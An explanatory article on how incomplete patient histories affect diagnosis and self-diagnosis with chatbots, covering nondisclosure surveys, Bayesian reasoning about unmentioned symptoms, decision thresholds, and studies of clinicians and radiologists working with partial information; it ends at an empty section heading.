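# Incomplete Patient Histories and Self-Diagnosis with Language Models

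## How a history leads to a diagnosis, and how it comes to be incomplete

Self-diagnosis is the attempt to work out, without a clinician, what illness explains one's symptoms. People have long used medical handbooks and search engines for this, and many now describe their symptoms to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own. The chatbot usually has little to go on beyond what the person types. Doctors call this kind of information the history. It includes what a patient reports about symptoms, their timing, past illness, medicines and circumstances, and it is often incomplete. A doctor can add a physical examination and tests, but a person using a chatbot mostly can't, so gaps in the history matter more in self-diagnosis.

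### From a list of possibilities to a decision

A 45-year-old woman with a sore calf could have a strained muscle, a skin infection, a burst cyst behind the knee, or a blood clot in a deep vein of the leg. This list of possible conditions is the differential diagnosis, and much of diagnosis consists of shortening and reordering it. If her history reveals that pain stopped her halfway through a run, a strain moves up the list. If it reveals that she got off a ten-hour flight five days ago, a clot moves up, because sitting still for long periods raises the risk. If an examination then finds that the sore calf is visibly bigger than the other, a clot becomes even more likely. An ultrasound scan can then show a clot directly or make one very unlikely.

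In some cases, even a complete history is not enough to make a diagnosis. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care patient with chest pain, shortness of breath and fatigue. The cause could be a heart attack or Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a usually temporary weakening of the heart muscle that often follows severe stress. Without an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries), the doctor may be unable to tell which.

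In *DYNAMICDX*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models on 71 neurology consultations built around videos of real patients. When the researchers gave the models the decisive test results instead of letting them choose their own tests, accuracy rose by 39 to 59 percentage points, to between 73.2% and 93.0%. The cases came from published reports, which tend to describe unusual cases, so the gap is probably smaller for common complaints such as a sore calf.

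Triage is the decision about how urgently a person needs care, and where. It uses the same facts as diagnosis but can lead to a different conclusion. A doctor may think the woman with the sore calf is more likely to have a strain than a clot and still send her for a scan the same day, because a clot that travels to the lungs can kill her. Even a firm diagnosis may not determine the urgency, since asthma may call for an inhaler at home or for an ambulance. Some findings show that a case is urgent before anyone knows the diagnosis. If the woman is also short of breath, that is a red flag, a finding that points to a dangerous condition and calls for prompt action. Unsafe triage is advice to wait, or to manage at home, when the condition needs urgent care.

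Symptom checker apps can identify the correct diagnosis but misjudge how urgently the patient needs care. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) tested apps on 45 vignettes, which are written patient cases. The apps listed the correct diagnosis first in 234 evaluations, but in 88 of these (37.6%) they gave the wrong urgency, erring toward too much care 46 times and too little 42 times. Some of these errors may reflect differences in how health systems sort patients, but the researchers doubted that this explained all of them, since countries mostly agree on what an emergency is.

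### The tools, and how many people use them

Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians, for instance by suggesting diagnoses or warning about a drug interaction, and the clinician can check the patient before acting on the advice. Symptom checkers are apps and websites for the public. They take a user's symptoms and medical history, usually through set questions, and return possible causes, a level of urgency, or both. General chatbots answer questions on any subject and will reply to a single vague sentence, with no form to fill in first.

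Asking chatbots about health has become ordinary, at least in the United States, where most of the polling comes from. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026. A quarter of them use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Overall, 34% use chatbots for at least one of the eight health reasons Pew listed, which is about two thirds of the 51% who use chatbots at all.

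Other polls found similar figures, which differ partly because the polls asked about different periods. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found 32% for the past year. A late 2025 survey by West Health and Gallup (West Health, 2026) found one in four, or over 66 million people, for the past 30 days. Few people turn to a chatbot first. YouGov put that share at 8%, compared with 24% for search engines and 22% for healthcare professionals.

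Many health conversations with language models have nothing to do with self-diagnosis. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or a condition. A news story carried by PBS (2026) describes a 42-year-old Texan on weight-loss injections who consults ChatGPT about her symptoms instead of calling her doctor. She says, "I'll just basically let ChatGPT know my status, how I'm feeling," so the history includes only what she thinks to mention.

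### Five ways to lose a detail

The woman with the sore calf may leave out the flight because she doesn't know it matters. This kind of gap is perhaps the hardest to close, since people can't volunteer a fact they don't recognise as relevant. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) describe an example from real chatbot logs. A user asked how to lower a laboratory value, and only later added that a clinician had called it genetic and not something to act on, which changes what a useful answer would be.

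She may also withhold something she knows matters, such as that she has been taking her sister's contraceptive pills, which can raise the risk of clots. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, studied how common this is using two online surveys of US adults in 2015. One recruited 2,011 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The other recruited 2,499 people aged 50 and over from a web panel. Participants reported whether they had "ever avoided telling a health care provider" each of seven things. In the first survey 81.1% had withheld at least one, and in the second 61.4% had.

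| What the person had avoided telling a clinician | First survey (mean age 36) | Second survey (mean age 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the clinician's recommendation | 45.7% | 31.4% |
| Did not understand the instructions | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Had an unhealthy diet | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| Did not take a prescription as instructed | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Did not exercise | 22.2% | 21.6% |
| Took a certain medication | 15.5% | 10.4% |
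| Took someone else's prescription medication | 13.9% | 8.8% |

People most often withheld information because they didn't want to be judged or lectured, a reason they gave for 81.8% of the omissions in the first survey and 64.1% in the second. In both surveys, people in worse health were somewhat more likely to have withheld something. For about a third of the omissions, people said "I didn't think it mattered," so some of what looks like concealment is innocent.

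These numbers are large but easy to overinterpret. The samples were not random. The question covered a lifetime of appointments, so 81.1% doesn't measure how often patients withhold something at a given visit. None of the seven items is a symptom. The surveys make it very plausible that people leave things out of a history out of embarrassment, but we can't tell from them how often the missing item would have changed the diagnosis.

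People may tell a chatbot more than they would tell a doctor. In the 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 18% of adults said they use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. A patient who doesn't fear being judged may well mention the borrowed pills, but she won't mention the flight if she sees no reason to.

Patients also misreport their symptoms and habits. A patient might say her pain started at the gym yesterday, when it had been there all week and the gym only made her notice it. Levy and colleagues repeat a rule from medical folklore that doctors should double what patients say they drink and halve what they say they exercise. I.M. Matters (2013), a publication of the American College of Physicians, reported on a study of 190 diagnostic errors in primary care, 78.9% of which involved a problem in the encounter between patient and clinician. The researchers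 listed inaccurate histories among the factors on the patient's side.

Sometimes a history is incomplete because nobody asked a question the patient could have answered. In the woman's case, no one asks whether she has ever had a clot before. *Leveraging LLM to identify missed information in patient-physician communication* (2025) examined visits for the common cold at US university clinics and found that physicians failed to collect information about daily habits, such as smoking, in 19% of them. The omissions had no significant effect on the diagnosis, but that may not hold for other conditions, because diagnosing a cold seldom depends on one answer.

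Finally, a patient can mention a detail that is left out of the notes. She tells the nurse that she got breathless on the stairs, but the note that reaches the doctor says only "calf pain." *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared video recordings of 49 visits at US veterans' clinics with the clinicians' notes. The notes included fewer than half of the issues that patients raised. Psychosocial matters appeared in 92% of notes when the clinician had brought them up, but in 45% when the patient had.

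Software that listens to the visit and drafts the note can miss what nobody says aloud. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area who had used such tools. One had discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a patient who had metastatic cancer. Both knew about the cancer, but neither said the word, and the note left it out. Doctors also described trouble with pertinent negatives, the symptoms and signs they look for and don't find. If a doctor checks for a lump, finds none and doesn't say so, the software can't record the finding. When a note omits a symptom, a later reader can't tell whether nobody mentioned it or the patient was asked and said no, and these two possibilities affect the probability of a disease differently.

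### What the counts of missing information cover

Papers on diagnostic AI, including one by Zhou and colleagues, still cite a figure for missing information that is more than twenty years old. It comes from *Missing clinical information during primary care visits* (Smith and colleagues, 2005), which surveyed 253 clinicians at 32 Colorado clinics about 1,614 visits. The clinicians reported that important information was missing in 13.6% of visits. Laboratory results were missing most often, in 6.1% of all visits, while information from the history and physical examination was missing in 3.7%. In 44% of the visits with missing information, clinicians thought its absence was at least somewhat likely to harm the patient.

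But the questionnaire covered only information that the clinician knew existed, as eWeek noted in its coverage, so a symptom the patient never mentioned could not count. Smith and colleagues mostly measured how often records were in the wrong place. The true share of visits with an incomplete history could be far higher than 13.6% without contradicting their findings.

*Missing Clinical Information in NHS hospital outpatient clinics* (Burnett, Deelchand et al., 2011) found a similar rate at three British teaching hospitals, where surgeons reported key information missing for 15% of 1,161 patients. The rate ranged from 4% at one hospital to 27% at another. In 58% of the cases with missing information, the surgeons relied on the patient to help fill the gap. In an ordinary clinic, the patient's memory and the medical record can each partly make up for gaps in the other, but a person using a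 chatbot often has only their memory to rely on.

Paruchuri and colleagues drew about 11,000 health conversations, containing 25,000 user messages, from two large public collections of chatbot logs. These conversations are a better guide to what people type than anything from a clinic. In 55% of them, the user sent only one message, so any question the chatbot asked in reply went unanswered. The average message was 24 tokens, or roughly 18 words.

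Eighteen words would be a very thin history, but most of these messages weren't meant as histories. Requests for information outnumbered any other kind of message almost four to one, and someone asking what a vasectomy is has no need to describe symptoms. The researchers give examples of incomplete context but don't report how often it occurs. The logs are also in English only, and some are several years old. Short exchanges with a single question and answer are normal in them, so users have little chance to mention a missing symptom later.

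Paruchuri and colleagues explain their method using a message in which a user reports dizziness, a runny nose, being unable to breathe, boredom and no appetite, and asks what is wrong. "I can't breathe" could mean a blocked nose or an emergency. Hua and colleagues describe a user who writes only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. If the user goes on to report weakness down one side of the body, they need emergency care at once. If they report a skipped meal, a quick recovery and no red flags, brief self-care advice may be enough. Until the user gives such details, the case is underdetermined, meaning that the available information does not settle the diagnosis or the safe action.

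Researchers can create such cases on purpose by deleting a sentence or a finding from a complete vignette and checking whether the program's answer changes, as one group did with sentences in prompts to ChatGPT. This is a removal test, and an answer that stays the same is called stable or, in some papers, robust. Stability is desirable when the deleted detail is irrelevant. If the woman with the sore calf also mentions that she is bored, deleting the boredom should not change the answer. If she deletes her breathlessness on the stairs, one hopes for sensitivity to information, meaning that the diagnosis, the confidence or the advice changes when a finding that matters is removed. If the chatbot tells her she has probably strained a muscle both with and without the breathlessness, the unchanged answer is not necessarily reassuring. The rest of her story may have been enough to go on, or it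 may be that the breathlessness should have sent her to hospital and the model gave it no weight the first time either.

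## What probability theory predicts when a symptom is not mentioned

The woman with the sore calf may not mention breathlessness because she has none, or because it didn't occur to her to bring it up. If a nurse asks and she says no, her denial makes a clot in the lungs less likely. Her silence when nobody asks is weaker evidence, and sometimes no evidence at all. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, provides a way to calculate how much weaker it is and to predict how a diagnosis should change when someone deletes a symptom from a history.

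### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

A headache makes a better worked example than a sore calf because one of its rare causes is very dangerous. A subarachnoid haemorrhage is bleeding into the space around the brain, often from a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery). Up to a quarter of patients die within 24 hours. The classic warning sign is a headache that peaks almost at once. *Spontaneous Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Carpenter, Hussain and colleagues, 2016), a review of 22 studies, gives these bleeds as the cause of about 1% of acute headaches. *External validation for sensitivity of the Ottawa subarachnoid hemorrhage rule*, from a Japanese hospital, gives a range of 0.7% to 2% for emergency patients with acute headache.

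Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A risk of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of disease, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

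Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people with a bleed have a sudden onset, and that 10% of people with other headaches do. A report of sudden onset then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises a patient's odds of a bleed from 1:99 to 9:99, a risk of 8.3%. If a doctor asks and she says the pain built up slowly, the ratio is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and her odds fall from 1:99 to 1:891, a risk of 0.11%.

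Real likelihood ratios for these bleeds are much weaker. Of the history items that Carpenter and colleagues pooled, neck pain raised the odds most, with a ratio of only 4.1. The single study they found on onset in under a minute gave a ratio of 0.91, which is close to useless. But that study covered 102 patients whose family doctors already suspected a bleed. A sudden onset was probably what had worried many of those doctors, so it couldn't do much to distinguish the patients who had a bleed from those who didn't. Emergency doctors also often disagree about which headaches count as sudden.

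*A Web-based Decision Tool to Estimate Subarachnoid Hemorrhage Risk* (Manella, Sivasankar and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype calculator that uses the same arithmetic. It starts from how common these bleeds are among emergency patients, adjusts for symptoms and scan results, and compares the result with the risk at which a lumbar puncture becomes worthwhile. (A lumbar puncture draws fluid from the lower spine, where blood from the bleed may show up.) The calculator treats symptoms as independent, which exaggerates the risk when two symptoms usually occur together, because the second adds little information. Users enter some findings through checkboxes, and on any such form an empty box may mean that the patient said no or that nobody asked.

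### How much silence is worth

Three quantities determine the likelihood ratio for an unmentioned symptom. Let s be the proportion of people with the disease who have the symptom, f the proportion of people without the disease who have it, and r the chance that someone who has the symptom mentions it without prompting.

A patient with the disease can be silent for two reasons. She may not have the symptom, which has probability 1 − s, or she may have it and not mention it, which has probability s(1 − r). Together these come to 1 − s·r. The same sum for a patient without the disease comes to 1 − f·r, so:

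likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − s·r) / (1 − f·r)

If everyone with the symptom mentions it, r is 1 and the formula becomes (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is the likelihood ratio of a denial. If nobody with the symptom mentions it, r is 0, the ratio is 1, and silence is uninformative. The formula assumes that people don't report symptoms they lack, don't volunteer that a symptom is absent, and are equally likely to mention a symptom they have whether or not they have the disease.

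The headache example uses r = 0.5, which is a guess, but not an unreasonable one. *Self-Reported Hindering Health Complaints of Community-Dwelling Older Persons* cites earlier research in which people named about half of their conditions in reply to an open question, and over a third only after seeing a card with examples. That research covered conditions rather than symptoms, and someone in sudden, severe pain may well be more forthcoming.

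In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people with acute headaches, 100 have a bleed. Of those 100, 90 had a sudden onset and 45 mention it. Of the other 9,900, 990 had a sudden onset and 495 mention it. That leaves 9,460 people who don't mention a sudden onset. Of these, 55 have a bleed, a risk of 0.58%, and 45 of those 55 did have a sudden onset. Silence reduces the risk from 1% by less than half, while a denial would reduce it by almost nine tenths.

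The answer depends heavily on r:

| Chance that a patient mentions a sudden onset (r) | Likelihood ratio of silence | Risk of a bleed after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.80% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.58% |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.35% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11% |

Designers of diagnostic software have often assumed the top row, usually without noticing. Their programs ignore any symptom the user doesn't enter. Peot and Shachter (2013) argue in *Learning From What You Don't Observe* that this is a mistake. When a doctor asks what is bothering a patient and hears only about a rash, she can infer that he probably doesn't have crushing chest pain, because he would have mentioned it. In their example, a heart attack and a disease that causes a rash each start with a probability of 1%. If the patient reports only the rash, the probability of a heart attack falls to 0.18%. The reverse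 inference is weaker, because a man with chest pain may not bother to mention a rash. If he reports only chest pain, the probability of the disease that causes the rash falls to 0.4%.

Peot and Shachter also tried the idea on a program for diagnosing trapped nerves in the hand and arm. They entered three symptoms of cubital tunnel syndrome, in which a nerve is trapped at the elbow. When the program ignored unmentioned symptoms, it rated carpal tunnel syndrome almost as likely, only because that condition was so common at the clinic. When the program took unmentioned symptoms into account, the competing diagnoses became less than a tenth as likely. This was a demonstration on one case, and the researchers assumed that patients mention 90% of their symptoms.

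They also suggest estimating how talkative a patient is from what the patient has said so far. Someone who has listed nine symptoms would probably have mentioned a tenth if they had it, so their silence is stronger evidence that the symptom is absent than the silence of someone who types one line. Chatbot users often write messages that short, and for those who do, r is probably low and silence is weak evidence.

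### From a risk to a decision

Risks of 0.58% and 0.11% both sound negligible, but they can call for different actions. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain how to find the risk at which a treatment becomes worthwhile, using a method by Pauker and Kassirer. Let B be the net benefit of acting when the patient has the disease, and H the net harm of acting when she doesn't. If the risk is p, acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Rearranging gives the action threshold:

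threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

By the same reasoning, if missing a bleed is 250 times as bad as doing an unneeded scan, a patient should have a scan when the probability of a bleed is above 1/251, or about 0.4%. Patients who haven't mentioned a sudden onset are above this threshold, while those who have denied one are below it. Treating an unmentioned sudden onset as a denied one therefore means that patients who didn't mention it don't get a scan they should have.

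With the other figures unchanged, this reversal happens only when a missed bleed is between about 171 and 891 times as bad as an unneeded scan. Carpenter and colleagues judged the benefit of angiography for a patient with a bleed to be 0.8 and its risk 0.02. That ratio of 40 puts the threshold at about 2.4%, so silence and denial would lead to the same decision. Angiography carries risks that a plain scan doesn't, so a lower threshold for the scan is reasonable, but the ratio of 250 is still an assumption. Patients may also weigh the harms differently. If a patient minds an unneeded scan twice as much, the threshold rises to about 0.8%, and silence alone no longer justifies a scan.

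*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 41-year-old woman who tells an online triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds or that it began as she lifted a suitcase. The tool doesn't ask, and it assigns her to routine follow-up. The paper uses the term "reasoning from silence" for drawing the right inference from such gaps, and cites a simulation of headache consultations in which language models did this poorly.

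Asking how the headache began was a better option for the tool than scanning her or sending her home. The table below compares three policies for the same 10,000 people, counting each missed bleed as being as bad as 250 unneeded scans. It assumes that people answer truthfully and that a scan always finds a bleed, which is close to true in the first six hours.

| Policy | Missed bleeds | Unneeded scans | Total cost (in unneeded scans) |
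|---|---|---|---|
| Read silence as denial, and scan only people who volunteer a sudden onset | 55 | 495 | 14,245 |
| Scan everyone | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Ask everyone about the onset, and scan those who say it was sudden | 10 | 990 | 3,490 |

Asking reduces the total loss by almost two thirds compared with scanning everyone, and the question itself adds almost nothing to that loss. However, asking misses ten bleeds that scanning everyone would catch. Whether that is acceptable depends on the same ratio of 250. Someone who thought a missed bleed was 1,000 times as bad, rather than 250, would scan everyone.

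A cautious rule that covers many patients can lead to many unnecessary investigations. The Ottawa rule, a checklist for deciding which headaches need investigation, flags any patient who is 40 or over or has at least one of five other features. It misses very few bleeds, but *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department* calculates that strict use of the rule would send 76% of patients without a bleed for further investigation, with no benefit to them.

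### Why an ideal reader can't gain from a deletion

Imagine a reader who knows all the relevant probabilities and applies Bayes' rule without error. To be right as often as possible, this reader names the most probable diagnosis each time. If that diagnosis has a probability of 70%, the reader is right in 70% of such cases. The best achievable average accuracy is therefore the probability of the leading diagnosis, averaged over all cases:

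best average accuracy = E[max P(d | information)]

Here d is a diagnosis, "max" selects the most probable one, and E is the average over cases. Removing information can never raise this number.

For example, suppose 100 people have sore calves, 60 from a strain and 40 from a clot. (Real clinics would see far fewer clots.) Of these, 28 people with clots and 6 with strains have recently been on a long flight. A reader who knows about the flights answers "clot" for the 34 flyers and is right 28 times, then answers "strain" for the other 66 and is right 54 times, for a total of 82 correct answers. If someone deletes the flights from the histories, the reader can no longer tell the two groups apart, and the best option is to answer "strain" for everyone, which is right 60 times.

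Deleting a detail always merges cases that the reader could have told apart, and one answer for the merged group can't beat the best answer for each part. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through the statistician I.J. Good's 1967 proof that free evidence never lowers a rational decision-maker's expected payoff, whether that payoff is accuracy, avoiding missed bleeds, or anything else. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had made a closely related argument in 1931.

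Good's proof also shows that deleting a detail does no harm when the same choice is best whatever the detail would have been. This is true of irrelevant details, such as boredom, which is about as common with a clot as with a strain. It is also true of redundant details. If a history already includes a ten-hour flight five days ago, deleting a second sentence about the same journey changes nothing.

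A detail can also be important without affecting accuracy. Even when a patient reports a sudden onset, there is a 91.7% chance that her headache is not caused by a bleed. "Not a bleed" is therefore the most probable answer with or without that detail, and it is right for 99% of patients overall. A researcher who deleted the onset from many headache cases and counted only correct first diagnoses would conclude that the deletion did no harm. But without the onset, the best policy in the table above is to scan everyone, which raises the cost from 3,490 to 9,900.

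A reader is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A well-calibrated reader's average confidence therefore equals their average accuracy. In the calf example, that average should fall from 82% to 60% when the history leaves out the flights.

In a single case, though, confidence can correctly rise when a symptom is left out. The patient with the sudden headache has a 91.7% chance of not having a bleed. If the history omits the sudden onset and the reader treats the gap as uninformative, that chance returns to 99%. The reader is now more confident without having made a mistake, even though this patient needed the scan. Only the average over many cases can show whether confidence responds to missing information as it should.

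A real doctor or language model will not necessarily do worse with less information. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the standard starting point, that seeing two facts is more informative than seeing only one of them. By a theorem of David Blackwell, more informative evidence is at least as useful to every ideal decision-maker, whatever they are deciding. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) point out that this holds only for someone who picks the best action after each new piece of evidence. They prove that a person or program following a fixed, imperfect rule can do worse with more evidence, and identify exactly which rules have this problem.

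In the table of policies, for example, ignoring what people volunteer about the onset and scanning everyone costs 9,900, while using what they volunteer but treating silence as denial costs 14,245. A distracting detail can also make an answer worse. If a mention of boredom leads a reader to suspect depression in someone who also can't breathe, deleting that mention will improve the answer. The mathematics doesn't determine how often this happens with language models, so an occasional improvement after a deletion is unsurprising, but it does show that the model was misusing the deleted sentence.

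### Why it matters how the gap arose

Statisticians call information missing at random when the chance that it is missing depends only on things the record does contain. Suppose a website records every patient's age and skips the question about onset for everyone over 80. If a patient is 85, the missing answer is no evidence of how her headache began. It has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the risk implied by the rest of her history.

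Symptoms are seldom missing at random from volunteered histories, because people are more likely to mention a symptom they have than one they don't. Peot and Shachter give an example in which a patient with a rash has a 95% chance of reporting it and a patient without one is one-fifth as likely to comment. Silence then multiplies the odds of a rash by about 0.06. A reader who treats the omission as random ignores this evidence about the illness.

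The illness can also affect whether people mention a symptom. A bleed may leave a patient too confused to describe how the pain began. If only 20% of people with a bleed and a sudden onset mention the onset, compared with 50% of people whose sudden headache has another cause, the risk of a bleed when a patient doesn't mention it is 0.86%, barely below the starting risk. If the pain of a bleed is instead so unusual that 80% mention the sudden onset, the risk falls to 0.30%, which is below the 0.4% threshold. Two patients with identical histories could therefore need different decisions, depending on why people like them leave the symptom out.

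In medical records, the clinician's choices also matter. *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN20 Networks* (2013) notes that the findings in a record depend on the patient's complaint, the doctor's beliefs, and the cost and risks of each test. This pattern can change partway through a diagnosis, so no single value of r fits a whole record. Researchers face the same difficulty. Carpenter and colleagues mention a study that used old records to check a decision rule for these bleeds. Whether the headache began during exertion was missing for a third of the patients, and researchers with such gaps must code the symptom as either unknown or absent.

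A removal test creates another kind of gap, because the experimenter chose which sentence to delete. The gap may have nothing to do with the patient's illness, but the model cannot detect this. Exam vignettes usually include every finding that matters, so it is sensible to treat an unmentioned symptom as absent in an exam, but dangerous to do so with a worried person's two-line message. The ideal response to a deletion therefore depends partly on whether the prompt looks like an exam question or a patient's message.

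### What removal tests should find

If a language model handles missing information roughly as an ideal reader would, removal tests should produce the following results.

- Deleting an irrelevant or redundant sentence should cost little or no accuracy.
- Deleting a finding that separates the leading diagnoses should cost a lot, as long as nothing else in the history can stand in for it. The test is only fair if someone has checked that the remaining text really leaves the case underdetermined.
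- Average confidence should fall by about as much as accuracy does. A model that loses 20 percentage points of accuracy and none of its confidence isn't registering the gap.
- When a dangerous condition remains possible, the model should ask about the missing finding or give more cautious advice, even if its first diagnosis stays the same. Sivanathan and colleagues describe clinicians as doing this with sparse histories: they consider more conditions, investigate more readily, and hold off on a decision while they ask. The researchers add that a test should also count unnecessary escalation, because otherwise a model could pass by sending everyone to hospital.

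## How clinicians and symptom checkers perform with partial information

Medical students often hear that a careful history leads to the diagnosis 80% of the time. If so, a person who describes their symptoms fully to a chatbot has already supplied most of what a doctor would use. An essay for Australian general practitioners, *a is for aphorism*, traces the figure to an experiment at a British outpatient clinic in the 1970s. The doctors in that experiment took complete histories, so it doesn't show that a person who leaves something out will usually get a wrong answer.

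### Where the 80% comes from

For *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (1975), Hampton, Harrison and colleagues asked physicians to write down a diagnosis after reading the family doctor's referral letter and taking the history, and again after examining the patient. Two months later, the researchers compared both diagnoses with the one the clinic had settled on. In 66 of 80 patients (82.5%), the diagnosis made from the letter and history matched the final one. The examination was useful in seven patients and laboratory tests in another seven.

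Later studies of the same design found similar figures. In a 1992 study of 80 outpatients, the history led internists to the final diagnosis in 61 (76%). *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000) found the same for 77 of 98 patients (79%). But the figure depends on the illness. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites a study by Leuppi and colleagues of 243 patients with chest symptoms, in which the diagnosis made after the history was correct for only 41%.

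The referral letters also contributed to the result for the 66 patients. In 37 of the 80 cases, the clinic's final diagnosis matched that of the family doctor, who could have examined the patient before writing. Those 37 included four patients whom neither the family doctor nor the clinic could diagnose. Hampton and colleagues left out 40 patients referred for high blood pressure, since a measurement had already settled the diagnosis. They also warned against applying their results elsewhere, because their patients had fairly non-urgent complaints and physical signs may matter far more in an emergency.

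Even if the 80% figure held everywhere, we could not use it to estimate how much accuracy a doctor loses when a tenth of the history is missing. The loss would be small if the missing part was redundant and large if it was the only clue, but the studies would count the patient as diagnosed from the history either way. Measuring the loss requires withholding part of the history and seeing how the doctor does without it, which none of these studies did.

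*The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) covers 119 primary care visits. Doctors thought of the correct diagnosis from the patient's main complaint alone in 78% of cases, and from the rest of the history in another 16%. Thinking of a diagnosis is easier than choosing it, so this result is only partly encouraging for people who type one line to a chatbot. Most doctors who hear "sore calf" will think of both a strain and a clot, but they still have to decide between them. The examination and quick laboratory tests did little to suggest the correct diagnosis and were more useful for ruling out the alternatives.

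A single answer can make a diagnosis much less likely. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement* also cites a study by Alboni and colleagues of 341 people who had fainted. Among those who fainted because of a heart problem, 95% had a history of heart disease, compared with 55% of the others. By the formulas in the previous section, reporting heart disease raises the odds of a cardiac cause by a factor of only 1.7, while denying it cuts them to about a ninth. If half of the people with heart disease don't mention it unless asked, silence cuts the odds by only about a quarter, so nearly all the value of this part of the history comes from asking about it.

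### Reading a scan without the history

Radiology studies come closest to testing how doctors perform when information is removed. A radiologist can read the same image twice, once with the patient's history and once without it, and a researcher can compare both readings with the true diagnosis.

Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, found 16 studies that made this comparison for various tests. Readers were more accurate overall with the clinical information, and it did not make them significantly less accurate in any study. The benefit was smaller in the ten studies that used real clinical information than in the six that used plausible invented information. Invented details are probably clearer and more focused than what doctors write on request forms. Vignettes have the same problem, so deleting a sentence from one may reduce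 accuracy more than the same omission would in real life.

Newer reviews mostly agree. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues reviewed 20 studies in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (2020) and concluded that clinical information improved accuracy and confidence. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* describes a later review of 22 studies by Yapp and colleagues. Performance improved with the history in 15 studies, did not change significantly in six and fell in one.

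The size of the effect varies a great deal with what is missing, as these examples from Castillo and colleagues show:

| What the radiologist did or didn't know | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly where an injured limb hurt (50 X-rays, 7 readers) | 72.3% correct | 80.3% correct |
| Where a foot hurt, marked on a drawing (226 X-rays, 7 readers) | 79% correct | 82% correct |
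| Symptoms pointing to a stroke (561 head CT scans) | 47% of strokes detected | 59% of strokes detected |
| The specific question the doctor wanted answered (79 neck MRI scans, 6 readers) | Abnormality described in 0% of cases | Abnormality described in 100% of cases |
| The clinical history (247 chest X-rays, 5 readers) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In most of these studies, the average loss is a modest 3 to 12 percentage points. The neck scans are the exception and show how an average can mislead. The abnormality was visible on every scan, but the radiologists described it only when someone had asked about it.

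The stroke figures are weaker evidence than the others because they compare different patients. A doctor who writes "sudden weakness on the left" on the form probably has a patient with a more obvious stroke, which may also be easier to see on the scan.

In one study, patients having an abdominal CT scan filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, past surgery and where it hurt. With the questionnaire, one radiologist found the cause of the pain in seven more of 100 patients, and another found it in four more. In a second study, researchers compared 315 imaging requests with the doctors' own notes and found that 135 requests (43%) were incomplete or inaccurate in a way that could have affected how the radiologist read the scan.

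The timing of the history can matter too. In a study of 64 children's X-rays, nine readers did better when they received the history before looking at the image. When they received it afterwards, they detected hardly more than with no history, perhaps because they had already decided what they were looking at. If something similar happens in a chat, a symptom the user adds in the fourth message may help less than the same symptom in the first.

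Wrong information can do more harm than none. Castillo and colleagues describe a study of 50 CT scans in which five reports were changed based on an incorrect request, and three of the five became less accurate. In another study, radiologists read ambiguous chest X-rays of children, some of them normal. They found more signs of disease on the normal X-rays when the researchers attached a history that suggested bronchiolitis, a common lung infection in infants.

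This tendency complicates the comparison, as *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* points out. Suppose a radiologist sees a doubtful shadow in a leg vein and calls it a clot because the form mentions a long flight. The reading is more likely to be right, but the doctor who ordered the scan already knew about the flight and will count it twice. The paper proposes a fairer test, which compares the combined accuracy of the history and the scan when the radiologist has seen the history and when they haven't. Double counting is less of a worry in self-diagnosis, because the chatbot is usually the only one interpreting the history.

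### When patients mention something only if asked

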